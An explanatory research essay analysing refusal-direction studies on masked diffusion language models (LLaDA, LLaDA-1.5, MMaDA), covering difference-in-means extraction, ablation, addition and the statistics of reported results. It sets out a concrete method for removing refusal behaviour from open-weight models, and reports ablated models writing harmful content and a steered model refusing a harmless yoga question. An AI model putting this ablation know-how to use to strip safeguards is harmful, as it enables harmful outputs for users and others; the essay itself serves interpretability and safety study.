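# Whether a single linear direction controls refusal in diffusion language models

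## What a refusal direction is, and how masked diffusion models write text

A refusal direction is a vector in a language model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Removing the part of each activation that lies along the refusal direction makes a chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and adding the vector makes it refuse harmless ones.

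The finding comes from autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, from left to right. Most chat models work this way. Masked diffusion models instead start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many passes. On each pass, every position in the text has access to every other. So it was unclear whether refusal in these models also depends on a single direction. The answer has some practical importance because anyone who has a model's weights can carry out the operation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter autoregressive model costs less than $5 in computing.

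### A concept as a direction

Both kinds of model are transformers, and a transformer keeps one vector for each token position. That vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Each layer adds to it the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. In LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, it holds 4,096 numbers per position and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model turns each position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

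Attention in an autoregressive model is causal, so position 10 can attend only to positions 1 to 10. A masked diffusion model uses bidirectional attention, which lets position 10 attend to every position, including those that are still masked.

For any vector v of length one in this 4,096-dimensional space, the dot product v·h gives the component of an activation h along v, or how far h extends in that direction. Many interpretability researchers suspect that models represent concepts as fixed directions, with a larger component along a direction meaning more of the concept. They have found candidate directions for truth, sentiment and humour, among others. Directions that merely correlate with a concept are easy to find, so a more informative test is to change the component in a model's activations and see how its behaviour changes.

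The standard recipe for finding a candidate is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, pick a layer and a token position, and average the activations there over each set:

r = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

v = r / ‖r‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, so v keeps the direction and drops the size. There are two things to do with v once it is in hand. Ablation subtracts from an activation its projection on v, so that nothing along v remains:

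h′ = h − (v·h) v

Addition pushes the activation along v by a chosen amount α:

h′ = h + α v

A made-up two-dimensional example shows what ablation and addition do. Suppose activations average (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (2, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). At the harmful mean, v·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). At the harmless mean, v·h = 2, and ablation gives the same point, (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Ablation therefore removes the average difference between the two sets that later layers could use at this position. Addition with α = 5 moves the harmless mean from (2, 1) to the harmful mean, (5, 5).

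Notice that ablation moved the harmless activation too. It zeroes whatever lies along v, and harmless prompts usually have something there. (In a real model this costs one dimension out of several thousand, which is why it can be nearly free. It needn't be, and one has to check.)

### The result in autoregressive models

Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Some had learned to refuse through preference optimisation and others through plain fine-tuning. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The team used 128 prompts of each kind to compute the means and another 32 of each to choose among the candidate vectors.

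Each combination of layer and token position yields its own difference in means, so there are many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues looked only at the post-instruction template tokens, the fixed chat formatting that follows the user's text and marks the start of the assistant's turn. Llama-3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

To rank them, the team scored each prompt by the log-odds that the first token of the response would be one that typically opens a refusal, such as "I" or "As". The winner is the vector whose ablation pushes this score lowest on the harmful validation prompts, provided that it also meets three conditions:

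- Adding the vector must bring the average score on harmless prompts above zero, which corresponds to better than even odds of a refusal opening.
- Ablating it must barely change behaviour on harmless prompts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without ablation (zero if the two distributions are identical), and the limit is 0.1.
- It must come from the first 80% of the layers. Near the output, a vector might simply encode the word "I", and erasing it would block the wording of a refusal without touching the decision.

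The first condition builds a little of the conclusion into the selection, since it excludes any vector that can't induce refusal. The selected vectors passed it by very different margins. The score under addition was 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, barely better than even odds. All 13 vectors passed the divergence check, with values from 0.014 to 0.092.

For the ablation test, the team removed the chosen direction at every layer and token position while the model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark they had not used to select the direction. They measured the keyword refusal rate, which is the share of responses containing any of twelve stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and the guard safety rate, which is the share that a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, labels safe. The models refused nearly all the requests without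 intervention. Ablation lowered both rates, and models complied with requests they had previously refused. For example, Llama-3 8B wrote a defamatory article claiming that a president was addicted to heroin.

Both measures are needed because they can give different results for the same response. An ablated Llama-3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, so its response contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything unsafe. An ablated Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal but then gave a harmful outline anyway.

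For the addition test, Arditi and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and added the full difference-in-means vector r at all token positions, but only at the layer it came from. The models began to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

To test what else ablation breaks, the team removed v from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation, and ran standard benchmarks. General knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic scores dropped by less than one percent on average. The worst exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The team suspects this is because its questions on conspiracies and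 stereotypes are close to what models refuse.

Researchers still use the method. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) extracted a refusal direction, then added and removed it to study why models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions. However, the models they used, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both predate 2026.

### What "mediated" claims

The word "mediated" in the title of the 2024 paper combines two claims, that removing the direction stops refusal and that adding it causes refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient. It is useful to distinguish the two claims when the same word is applied to a different kind of model.

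Either claim could hold without the other. A direction might carry a general signal that refusal requires but that doesn't trigger it. Erasing that direction would stop refusals, but adding more of it would have no effect. (The divergence check makes this less likely, because erasing a general signal should also disturb harmless prompts.) Alternatively, two separate directions might each trigger refusal on their own. Adding either one would cause refusals, but removing one wouldn't stop them because the other would still trigger them. A paper that tests only removal therefore provides no evidence about addition, whereas the 2024 paper showed both.

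Together, the two claims mean that this vector works, but not that it is the only direction that does. Later research found several in autoregressive models.

The original data also contain a hint that removing the direction has limits. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited Llama-2 7B on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. It gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but to 22.6% with Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe and ethical. For Llama-2 70B, the rate dropped from 62.9% to 4.4%. Qwen models showed no such sensitivity, even with Llama-2's system prompt. Something other than this one direction seems able to keep Llama-2's responses harmless when the system prompt includes explicit safety instructions, but Arditi and colleagues did not work out what it was.

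It is unclear what the vector represents. The method contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, and a chat model refuses most of the former and answers most of the latter, so the difference in means mixes the harmfulness of the prompt with the model's upcoming refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent harm or danger, or might have no simple interpretation, and they use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does. Epifantsev and colleagues instead contrasted prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, which targets refusal more directly.

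### How a masked diffusion model writes

LLaDA, presented in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), made masked diffusion work at a size comparable to ordinary chat models. For each training text, Nie and colleagues drew a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1, replaced each token with a special mask token with probability t, and trained the model to predict the hidden tokens from the remaining ones. Some training examples were nearly complete, while others were nearly all masks, which prepared the model to write from nothing. When they fine-tuned LLaDA on instructions, they left the prompt visible and masked only tokens of the response.

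Generation runs this process backwards:

1. Put the prompt in front of a response that consists only of mask tokens. The person running the model chooses the length of the response in advance.
2. Run the model once over the whole sequence. It predicts a token for every masked position at the same time. One such pass is a denoising step.
3. Keep the predictions in which the model has the highest confidence. These tokens now stand in the text.
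4. Turn the remaining predictions back into masks.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no masks are left.

The schedule sets how many predictions the model keeps at each step. To lower the masking ratio from t to s, a denoising step must re-mask, on average, a fraction s/t of its predictions. For example, suppose the model writes an eight-token response in four evenly spaced steps. The first step lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.75, so the model predicts eight tokens, keeps two and re-masks six. The second lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5, so the model re-masks two thirds of its six new predictions, leaving four masks. The third step leaves two masks, and the fourth fills them in. Using fewer steps makes generation faster but, past some point, makes the text worse, because the model has to choose many tokens at once without knowing what the others will be.

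Nie and colleagues point out that, in principle, the tokens to re-mask should be chosen at random. Re-masking the tokens the model is least confident about is a heuristic that gives better text. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure formally. In its version, a token stays fixed once the model has committed it, and only the guesses at positions that are still masked can change from one denoising step to the next.

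The order in which the model writes words therefore depends on its confidence. It may fill in the last word of a sentence before the first, and a phrase like "I'm sorry" can become fixed at any point in the process, whereas an autoregressive model that opens with a refusal writes those words first.

In practice the order is less free than that, because people often run these models in generation blocks. The response is split into blocks from left to right, and the model finishes all the denoising steps for one block before it starts the next. Within a block, it can fill in the tokens in any order. In LLaDA, the whole response, including later blocks, starts as masks. Some newer models add a new block of masks only when the previous one is complete, and stop when an end-of-text token appears.

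### The models

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, so any refusal behaviour it has did not come from an autoregressive model's weights. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, and used no reinforcement learning. LLaDA-1.5 is a variant with further preference training. MMaDA is a multimodal diffusion model for images and text, and the relevant version here is MMaDA-8B-MixCoT.

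Dream, by contrast, started with the 7 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary autoregressive model (*Masks Can Be Distracting*, 2025). Its developers then retrained it for diffusion on 0.6 trillion tokens, far fewer than the 18 trillion used to train Qwen (Nie, Min and colleagues, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026). If a single direction controls refusal in Dream, the structure behind it might therefore be left over from Qwen. The same finding in LLaDA would be better evidence about the effects of diffusion training.

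Masked diffusion models refuse harmful requests about as often as autoregressive models do. On plainly harmful prompts with no jailbreak, Rahimi and colleagues measured refusal rates of 83% for LLaDA, 84% for LLaDA-1.5 and 89% for Dream. The autoregressive models in the same comparison ranged from 53% for Qwen2.5 to 88% for Gemma, with Llama-3 at 83%.

Newer masked diffusion models are larger and better than these, but the activation experiments on refusal mostly concern the older models at the 8-billion-parameter scale. The largest masked diffusion model described in print appears to be LLaDA2.0, with 100 billion parameters (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025). One of the newest is iLLaDA (Nie, Min and colleagues, June 2026), which has the same depth and width as LLaDA and was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Its base version slightly beats Qwen2.5-7B on average across the paper's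 benchmarks, but its instruction-tuned version still trails its Qwen counterpart by 10 points.

### Why one fixed vector might not be enough

In an autoregressive model, the prompt's activations don't change as the model writes its response. Causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the software processes the prompt once, stores the results and reuses them for every new token. A direction measured at the last template token therefore describes activations that stay fixed for the rest of the response.

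Nie and colleagues mention that LLaDA is incompatible with this kind of storage, although later work adapted cache-like shortcuts to diffusion models. The incompatibility arises because prompt positions attend to response positions. The response changes at every denoising step, so the prompt activations change too. A response that takes 64 steps gives 64 different activations at the same layer of the same template token. At the first step, the input is the request followed only by masks. By the fortieth, the request is followed by most of a reply, which may already be a refusal or contain part of a set of harmful instructions. An activation in a masked diffusion model therefore has three coordinates (layer, position and denoising step), while a prompt activation in an autoregressive model has only layer and position.

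*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) applies the method of Arditi and colleagues to LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA. It computes the difference in means from a single forward pass over the prompt alone, with no response attached, not even a masked one. It then ablates that one vector at every layer, position and denoising step. The measured state never occurs during generation, when a response at some stage of completion always follows the prompt. These models have no first token whose probability reveals a refusal, so candidate vectors are compared by the safety of whole responses under Llama Guard 2.

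A vector computed from the prompt alone may not work at every denoising step. The architecture permits the contrast between harmful and harmless requests to point one way when the response is blank and another way when it is nearly full, in which case the vector would fit some steps and miss others. But the contrast could also keep the same direction throughout, because the request itself never changes, and the architecture permits that too.

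## Where the direction can be found under causal and bidirectional attention

A chat template puts fixed tokens before the user's instruction to open the user's turn, and after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate vectors only from the tokens after the instruction. In an autoregressive model, the tokens before it could not have supplied any, because causal attention prevents their activations from depending on the instruction. Attention in a masked diffusion model is bidirectional, so those earlier tokens can supply candidates too.

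### Why the difference is exactly zero under causal attention

Write h(i, l) for the activation at position i at the start of layer l. In an autoregressive model, each layer computes h(i, l+1) from h(1, l) up to h(i, l) and from nothing else. The rest is an induction over layers:

1. At the start of the first layer, h(i, 1) is the embedding of token i, so it depends on that token alone.
2. Suppose that at layer l, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The layer then computes h(i, l+1) from activations that depend only on tokens 1 to i, so h(i, l+1) depends only on those tokens too.
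3. The same therefore holds at every layer.

Now let the template begin every prompt with the same k tokens. At each of those k positions, the activation at a given layer is some constant c, whatever the instruction. The mean over harmful prompts is c and the mean over harmless prompts is c, so

r = c − c = 0

More prompts don't help, and neither does a different layer. The next step of the recipe, dividing r by its length, becomes 0/0. (On a real computer, rounding errors may leave a tiny remainder. Dividing that by its length gives a perfectly respectable-looking unit vector made of noise.)

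Stored prompts can be reused because of the same property. The keys and values (the vectors that attention reads from each position) for earlier tokens do not change between generation steps, which *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) writes as an equation.

In their abstract, Shnaidman and colleagues call pre-instruction tokens "typically ineffective" in autoregressive models. The derivation supports the stronger claim that, with a fixed template, no vector exists at those tokens. The paper reports no experiment with pre-instruction vectors on an autoregressive model, but this omission matters little because such an experiment would mainly test whether the software handles the template correctly.

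Under causal attention, any token after the instruction can carry the information, and the one that gave the best vector varied across the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied. In nine models it was the last template token. In Yi 6B and both Llama-3 models it was the fifth from the end, which is the marker that closes the user's turn and the first template token whose activation can depend on the whole instruction. In Gemma 2B it was the second from the end. Later work on autoregressive models has kept to this region. For example, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) takes its candidates from the final template positions.

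### A three-token example

Suppose a prompt consists of a template token T, a one-word instruction X and a second template token E. Each activation is a single number to keep the arithmetic simple. T starts at 3 and E at 6. X starts at 9 if the instruction is harmful and at 3 if it is harmless.

Suppose attention is uniform, so one layer adds to each position's value the average of the values at all positions it can attend to. Under causal attention, T can attend only to itself, so it becomes 3 + 3 = 6 for both instructions. Under bidirectional attention, T receives the average of all three numbers. With the harmful instruction, the average is (3 + 9 + 6)/3 = 6, so T becomes 9. With the harmless one, the average is (3 + 3 + 6)/3 = 4, so T becomes 7.

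| Position | Causal: harmful | Causal: harmless | Causal: difference | Bidirectional: harmful | Bidirectional: harmless | Bidirectional: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (before) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| X (instruction) | 15 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| E (after) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

After a second layer of the same kind, the difference at T is still 0 under causal attention but rises to 6 under bidirectional attention.

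In this toy model, T and E have the same difference because uniform attention gives both the same average. Real attention weights are uneven, and training determines them. A position might put almost no weight on the instruction, but the weight can't be exactly zero because softmax, which produces the weights, never returns zero. *Polestar* (2026) uses this fact in a first-order analysis of how a change at one position spreads to the rest. The changes it considers occur between denoising steps, when a mask becomes a word, but the algebra is the same when one instruction replaces another. So bidirectional attention makes a nonzero difference at T possible, and in practice almost certain, but doesn't determine its size.

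LLaDA is convenient for testing this because it closely resembles Llama 3. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, describes its architecture as largely that of Llama 3 with the causal mask removed. Nie and colleagues also changed the type of attention heads, shrank the MLP to compensate and adapted the tokenizer to their data, but these changes don't affect which positions a token can attend to. The models also differ in training data and training objective. Llama 3 cannot have a refusal direction at a pre-instruction token because of its causal mask, so one found in LLaDA would depend on the mask's removal. A difference between the models' post-instruction directions could have many causes.

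*LLaDA-V* compares the full bidirectional mask with an intermediate one, which allows attention in both directions within a conversation turn but only backwards between turns. Under the intermediate mask, the marker that opens the user's turn could still carry information about the instruction, because both are in the same turn, but the prompt's activations would not depend on the response. Running the refusal experiments on such a model would separate two effects that LLaDA combines, bidirectional attention within the prompt and attention from the prompt to the response.

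### How padding could disturb the comparison

The proof assumed the same tokens at the same positions in every prompt. Padding can break this assumption. Prompts processed together must have equal lengths, so software adds meaningless pad tokens to the shorter ones, often on the left. If the attention mask hides the pads, they have no effect. Shifting the prompt to the right has no effect by itself, because Llama 3 and LLaDA both encode position in a way that depends on the distance between tokens. If the mask doesn't hide the pads, they count as part of the prompt.

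Suppose the harmful prompt in the example gets one unhidden pad with the value 0 on its left, and the harmless prompt gets none. Under causal attention, T becomes 3 + (0 + 3)/2 = 4.5 in the harmful prompt and stays at 6 in the harmless one. The difference should be 0 but is −1.5, which reflects prompt length rather than harmfulness. Under bidirectional attention, T becomes 3 + (0 + 3 + 9 + 6)/4 = 7.5 in the harmful prompt, against 7 in the harmless one, so the pad reduces the true difference of 2 to 0.5.

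This mistake happens in practice. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, note that leaving out the attention mask in a widely used software library makes the model treat pads as real input. They deliberately reproduced the error in ten autoregressive chat models, with up to 128 pads before the prompt, and recomputed the refusal direction each time. The direction generally shifted along with the activations, which drifted most in the two Llama-2 models and two small Qwen models and barely at all in the Gemma models. With 128 pads, Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 77.5% of harmful requests, most of which it would otherwise have refused. The experiment shows that pads can move a refusal direction. It does not show how much of a false direction unequal padding creates, because the team always put the same number of pads before harmful and harmless prompts.

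Shnaidman and colleagues' diagram of the extraction procedure shows pads to the left of the prompt, but they do not state whether the model could attend to those pads. LeVi is an author of both papers, so the group was presumably aware of the risk. LLaDA's training does not protect against it. Nie and colleagues padded short training examples with end-of-text tokens after the response and treated these as normal tokens, so pads on the left would be an unfamiliar input.

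I'd expect any damage to be limited,

because ablating a vector that encoded nothing but prompt length should not make a model comply with harmful requests. A partly contaminated vector would more likely work less well than a clean one.

### What bidirectional attention does not predict

Bidirectional attention lets information about the instruction reach earlier tokens. It does not follow that the information takes the form of a refusal direction.

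The difference in means might miss a signal at T that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. Suppose half of the harmful prompts move the activation at T by +2, the other half move it by −2, and harmless prompts leave it unchanged. The size of the shift would separate harmful from harmless prompts, yet the difference in means would be zero. The recipe can also return a direction when there is no such signal. Under bidirectional attention, two random samples of harmless prompts will almost never have exactly the same average at T, so the recipe returns a unit vector for them too. Obtaining a vector from a pre-instruction token therefore doesn't show that the vector controls refusal, which has to be tested by ablating it.

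The architecture also does not limit the information about refusal to one dimension. The method subtracts one average from another, so it would produce one vector per layer and position even if refusal depended on five directions.

Finally, the information may be present without affecting the response. Text-to-image models offer a precedent. *Padding Tone* (2025) studied six of them and found that pad tokens sometimes work as "registers" that store information about the prompt for later use. It tested whether, and at which stage, the pads matter in each model by swapping them for clean ones. Tokens with no content of their own can thus carry information about a prompt, but whether a model uses it depends on what it learned in training.

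### How the candidates were extracted and selected

Shnaidman and colleagues started with 128 harmful prompts that the model refuses and 128 harmless ones. They ran the model once on each prompt alone and recorded the activations at the template tokens before and after the instruction. This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token.

Research on speeding up diffusion models gives some reassurance about measuring a state that never occurs during generation. *d²Cache* (2025) found that the keys and values of prompt tokens change much less between consecutive denoising steps than those of masked tokens, which change rapidly just before the model fills them in. *dKV-Cache* (2025) found that tokens become fairly stable once the model has filled them in. But small changes can add up over 64 steps, and going from no response to a fully masked one is a different kind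 of change from those measured.

In another version of the steering paper, Shnaidman and colleagues averaged activations over all the prompt tokens instead of treating each template token separately. As a more direct check, they also tried extracting the direction with a fixed number of masks after the prompt, and report that this did not improve results. They give no figures, and they tested only a fully masked response, not a partly written one.

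The team ablated each candidate vector while the model responded to 32 validation prompts from HarmBench, and kept the one that gave the lowest guard safety rate.

This rule judges whole responses, whereas Arditi and colleagues used only the probabilities for the first token of the response, which takes one forward pass per prompt. With 160 candidates, 32 prompts and 64 denoising steps, judging whole responses would take 327,680 forward passes instead of 5,120. But it measures something closer to what matters, because a vector that merely prevents the model from opening with "I'm sorry" does not score better if the rest of the response is harmless.

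The selection algorithm has no counterpart to the three conditions that Arditi and colleagues imposed. How much this matters varies:

- Without a limit on depth, a vector from the last few layers could win by blocking the wording of refusals. Judging the whole response makes this less likely, and LLaDA's winning vector, from layer 23 of 32, would have met the old limit anyway.
- Without a check on harmless prompts, a vector could win even though its removal damages ordinary answers. The guard offers partial protection, since it would probably label gibberish as safe, so a vector that wrecked the model altogether would score badly. Subtler damage would go unnoticed at this stage.
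- Without a test of addition, nothing in the selection favours a vector that can also cause refusals. The procedure searches for a direction whose removal stops refusal, and it can't show more than that.

The last omission also has an advantage, because if adding the selected vector did induce refusal, the selection rule could not be the reason.

### Where the effective vectors were

The validation scores for each model form a grid of layers by template tokens, with each cell showing the guard safety rate after ablation. In LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, the effective vectors cluster in the middle-to-late layers and at a few token positions, some of which come before the instruction. This confirms the architectural prediction that a contrast measured at a token before the instruction can yield a vector whose removal makes the model comply. That could not happen in an autoregressive model with a fixed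 template.

The direction is also concentrated in certain layers of autoregressive models. The vectors that Arditi and colleagues selected came from between 26% and 78% of the way through their models, and LLaDA's came from about 72%. The best vector in Llama-3 8B, the autoregressive model most similar to LLaDA, came much earlier, at roughly 40%, but one vector from each of two differently trained models is weak evidence of a general shift.

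The concentration at a few positions is more informative. With uniform attention, as in the three-token example, every template token would receive the same information and the map would show no difference among them. LLaDA evidently concentrates the relevant contrast at particular tokens. When Shnaidman and colleagues repeated the extraction with Chinese prompts and mapped the post-instruction tokens, the strongest effects were again in a small region, around the fourth token from the end and layers 18 to 24. The similarity between the maps for LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 is weaker evidence, because LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA.

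MMaDA shows no such localisation. This may be because it refuses only about a quarter of plainly harmful requests, so ablation has less refusal to remove and differences between candidates are harder to detect. Its averages may also be noisier. Shnaidman and colleagues do not make clear whether they counted the 128 harmful prompts before or after discarding those the model answered. If they counted before discarding, MMaDA's harmful average might rest on only 30 or so prompts. Or MMaDA may handle refusal more diffusely. The map can't distinguish between these explanations.

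In all three models, the best vector came from a post-instruction token, but this does not show that these tokens are better sources. With 32 validation prompts, one response changes the guard safety rate by 3 points, and a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of about 7 points, so neighbouring cells near the top of the ranking are hard to tell apart. If the two kinds of token were equally good and equally numerous, the best vector would come from a post-instruction token in all of three independent models one time in eight. LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 are hardly independent, so the chance is probably higher. On the separate test prompts, pre- and post-instruction vectors performed about equally well.

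The maps don't show whether the model uses the information at the pre-instruction tokens. Shnaidman and colleagues extracted a vector at one position but ablated it at all of them. In the three-token example, T and E carry the same difference, so ablating a vector measured at T would also remove the contrast at E. Ablation would therefore still work if the later layers read only E, and T would just be a convenient place to measure the vector. Ablating the vector at the pre-instruction tokens alone would show whether the model uses the information there. The team restricted the intervention to the prompt or to the response, but not to individual template tokens.

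## What happens when the direction is removed

Without its refusal direction, LLaDA complies with most of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Shnaidman and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, ablating a single selected vector at every layer, token position and denoising step. They had extracted and selected the vector using other prompts, which matters because a vector chosen from many candidates nearly always performs better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones.

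The ablation covers every layer because each layer adds to the residual stream. Ablating LLaDA's vector only at layer 23, where it came from, would let layers 24 to 32 add that component back.

The team ran the test twice on each model, once with the best vector from the pre-instruction tokens and once with the best vector from the post-instruction tokens. Each run used 100 prompts, so each percentage is also a count. The ranges in parentheses are exact 95% confidence intervals for that count.

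| Model and measure | Unmodified | Pre-instruction vector ablated | Post-instruction vector ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, keyword refusal rate | 97 (91–99) | 4 (1–10) | 0 (0–4) |
| LLaDA, guard safety rate | 99 (95–100) | 19 (12–28) | 16 (9–25) |
| LLaDA-1.5, keyword refusal rate | 98 (93–100) | 6 (2–13) | 7 (3–14) |
| LLaDA-1.5, guard safety rate | 100 (96–100) | 20 (13–29) | 19 (12–28) |
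| MMaDA, keyword refusal rate | 26 (18–36) | 12 (6–20) | 16 (9–25) |
| MMaDA, guard safety rate | 50 (40–60) | 25 (17–35) | 31 (22–41) |

When the post-instruction vector was ablated, none of LLaDA's responses contained a stock refusal phrase, and Llama Guard 2 labelled 84 of them harmful. Ablating the pre-instruction vector had nearly as large an effect.

### What the two measures miss

The keyword count misses any refusal phrased in unusual words, such as a reply that stealing medical records is a crime. A high guard safety rate after ablation may mean either that the model still refuses or that it no longer works.

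In another version of their paper, Shnaidman and colleagues ran into this problem when they ablated a direction only at the response tokens. Keyword refusals fell to zero, which on its own would look like complete success, but the guard safety rate stayed at 95% because the model often wrote empty or nearly empty responses.

A general breakdown of the model can't explain the low rates of 16% and 19% for LLaDA, though, since nonsense would have raised them.

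Some responses were classified as safe even though they contained no stock refusal phrase. With the post-instruction vector ablated, LLaDA gave 16 safe responses and no stock refusals, so all 16 were of this kind. With the pre-instruction vector ablated, it gave 19 safe responses and 4 stock refusals, so at least 15 were. These could be refusals in unusual words, harmless attempts at the task, nonsense, or classifier mistakes, but the totals don't show how many there were of each.

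### How much 100 prompts can settle

Zero refusals in 100 responses doesn't mean that the ablated model never refuses. If its true refusal rate on requests like these were p, the chance of seeing no refusals at all would be

(1 − p)^100

A count of zero is compatible with any true rate up to about 3.6%. At a true rate of 3.6%, the probability of a zero count is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval.

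This hardly affects the main result. Ablation cut refusals by LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 from nearly all requests to at most 7 in 100, and the intervals before and after are far apart.

The comparison between pre- and post-instruction vectors is far less secure. Both columns come from the same 100 prompts, so only the prompts on which the two vectors gave different outcomes carry any information about which is better. If the vectors were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. The strongest possible evidence for a gap of d prompts is then d disagreements that all fall on the same side, which has a two-sided probability of

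2 × (1/2)^d

Whatever the results on individual prompts, the p-value is at least 0.125 for a gap of four, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. A gap of five or fewer therefore can't reach the conventional 5% threshold.

Nearly every pre–post difference in the table is too small to meet this standard. The gaps are 4 and 3 points for LLaDA, 1 and 1 for LLaDA-1.5, and 4 for MMaDA's keyword rate. Only the 6-point gap in MMaDA's guard safety rate could meet it, and only if the two vectors led to the same label on all the other 94 prompts, which is unlikely. If they had disagreed on 20 prompts, 13 one way and 7 the other, the probability would be 0.26. The table gives no reason to prefer post-instruction vectors, but it doesn't prove that the two kinds are equal, since a test of this size could easily miss a true difference of several points.

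One difference between LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 is harder to attribute to chance. With post-instruction vectors, LLaDA gave 0 refusals and LLaDA-1.5 gave 7, so LLaDA-1.5 was the model that refused in all seven disagreements. If either model were equally likely to be the one that refused, the probability of all seven falling on the same side would be 0.016. But this is the most striking of four comparisons between the two models, and it would take more prompts to show that LLaDA-1.5's extra preference training made its refusals slightly harder to remove.

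Only one of the drops from the unmodified models may not be statistically significant. MMaDA's keyword rate with the post-instruction vector fell from 26 to 16, and the significance of that drop depends on how many refusals ablation removed and how many it created. The probability of such a result by chance is 0.002 if ablation removed 10 and created none, but about 0.08 if it removed 18 and created 8. MMaDA's other three drops are significant at the 5% level however the removed and created refusals break down.

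The intervals account only for chance variation in which prompts were in the test. They don't account for the choice of the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts used to compute the vector. They are also calculated as if JailbreakBench were a random sample of harmful requests, which isn't true of any benchmark.

### Is the effect consistent across models?

In their abstract, Shnaidman and colleagues describe the subspace behind refusal as "consistent" and "approximately one-dimensional" in several masked diffusion models. All twelve ablated figures in the table are below their baselines, but the size of the drop is inconsistent.

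MMaDA's keyword refusal rate started at 26%, so it couldn't have fallen by more than 26 points. That explains a small drop in points, but not why so many of MMaDA's refusals remained. As a share of the original refusals, the net reduction with the two vectors was 96% and 100% for LLaDA, 94% and 93% for LLaDA-1.5, and only 54% and 38% for MMaDA. MMaDA refused about a quarter as often as LLaDA before ablation, but more often than LLaDA afterward.

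MMaDA's remaining refusals have several possible explanations. The vector may be a poor estimate of MMaDA's refusal direction, if it was computed from too few refused prompts. Some of the "refusals" may be ordinary sentences that contain a phrase from the list of refusal phrases. Or refusal in MMaDA may depend on something besides this vector. Only the last explanation would be evidence against the claim that one direction controls refusal, and the experiment can't distinguish between the three.

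The abstract also describes the method as substantially more effective than prompt-based and optimisation-based attacks, but on MMaDA, ablation does not beat the prompt-based baselines on every measure. This comparison is limited evidence about whether a single refusal direction exists. A model could have one and still be so easy to jailbreak with prompts that they work as well as ablation. Ablation could also beat every prompt on a model whose refusals depend on several directions, if it removed the most important one.

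The strong results therefore come from LLaDA and a further-trained version of it. The MMaDA results are evidence that removing such a vector weakens refusal in a third model, but they don't show that refusal there depends almost entirely on it.

### Would any direction have done?

Shnaidman and colleagues report no result for ablating a random or unrelated direction, which is the most important missing control. Without it, the experiment can't rule out that refusal in these models is so fragile that many other disturbances of the activations would also break it.

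Adding arbitrary directions weakens refusal in autoregressive models. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 random directions for each of three chat models and added each one at the middle layer, to both prompt and response tokens. They used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests, and the unmodified models complied with none of them. With a random direction added, Llama-3.1 8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8% of the time. Across models and prompts, the rate ranged from 1% to 13%.

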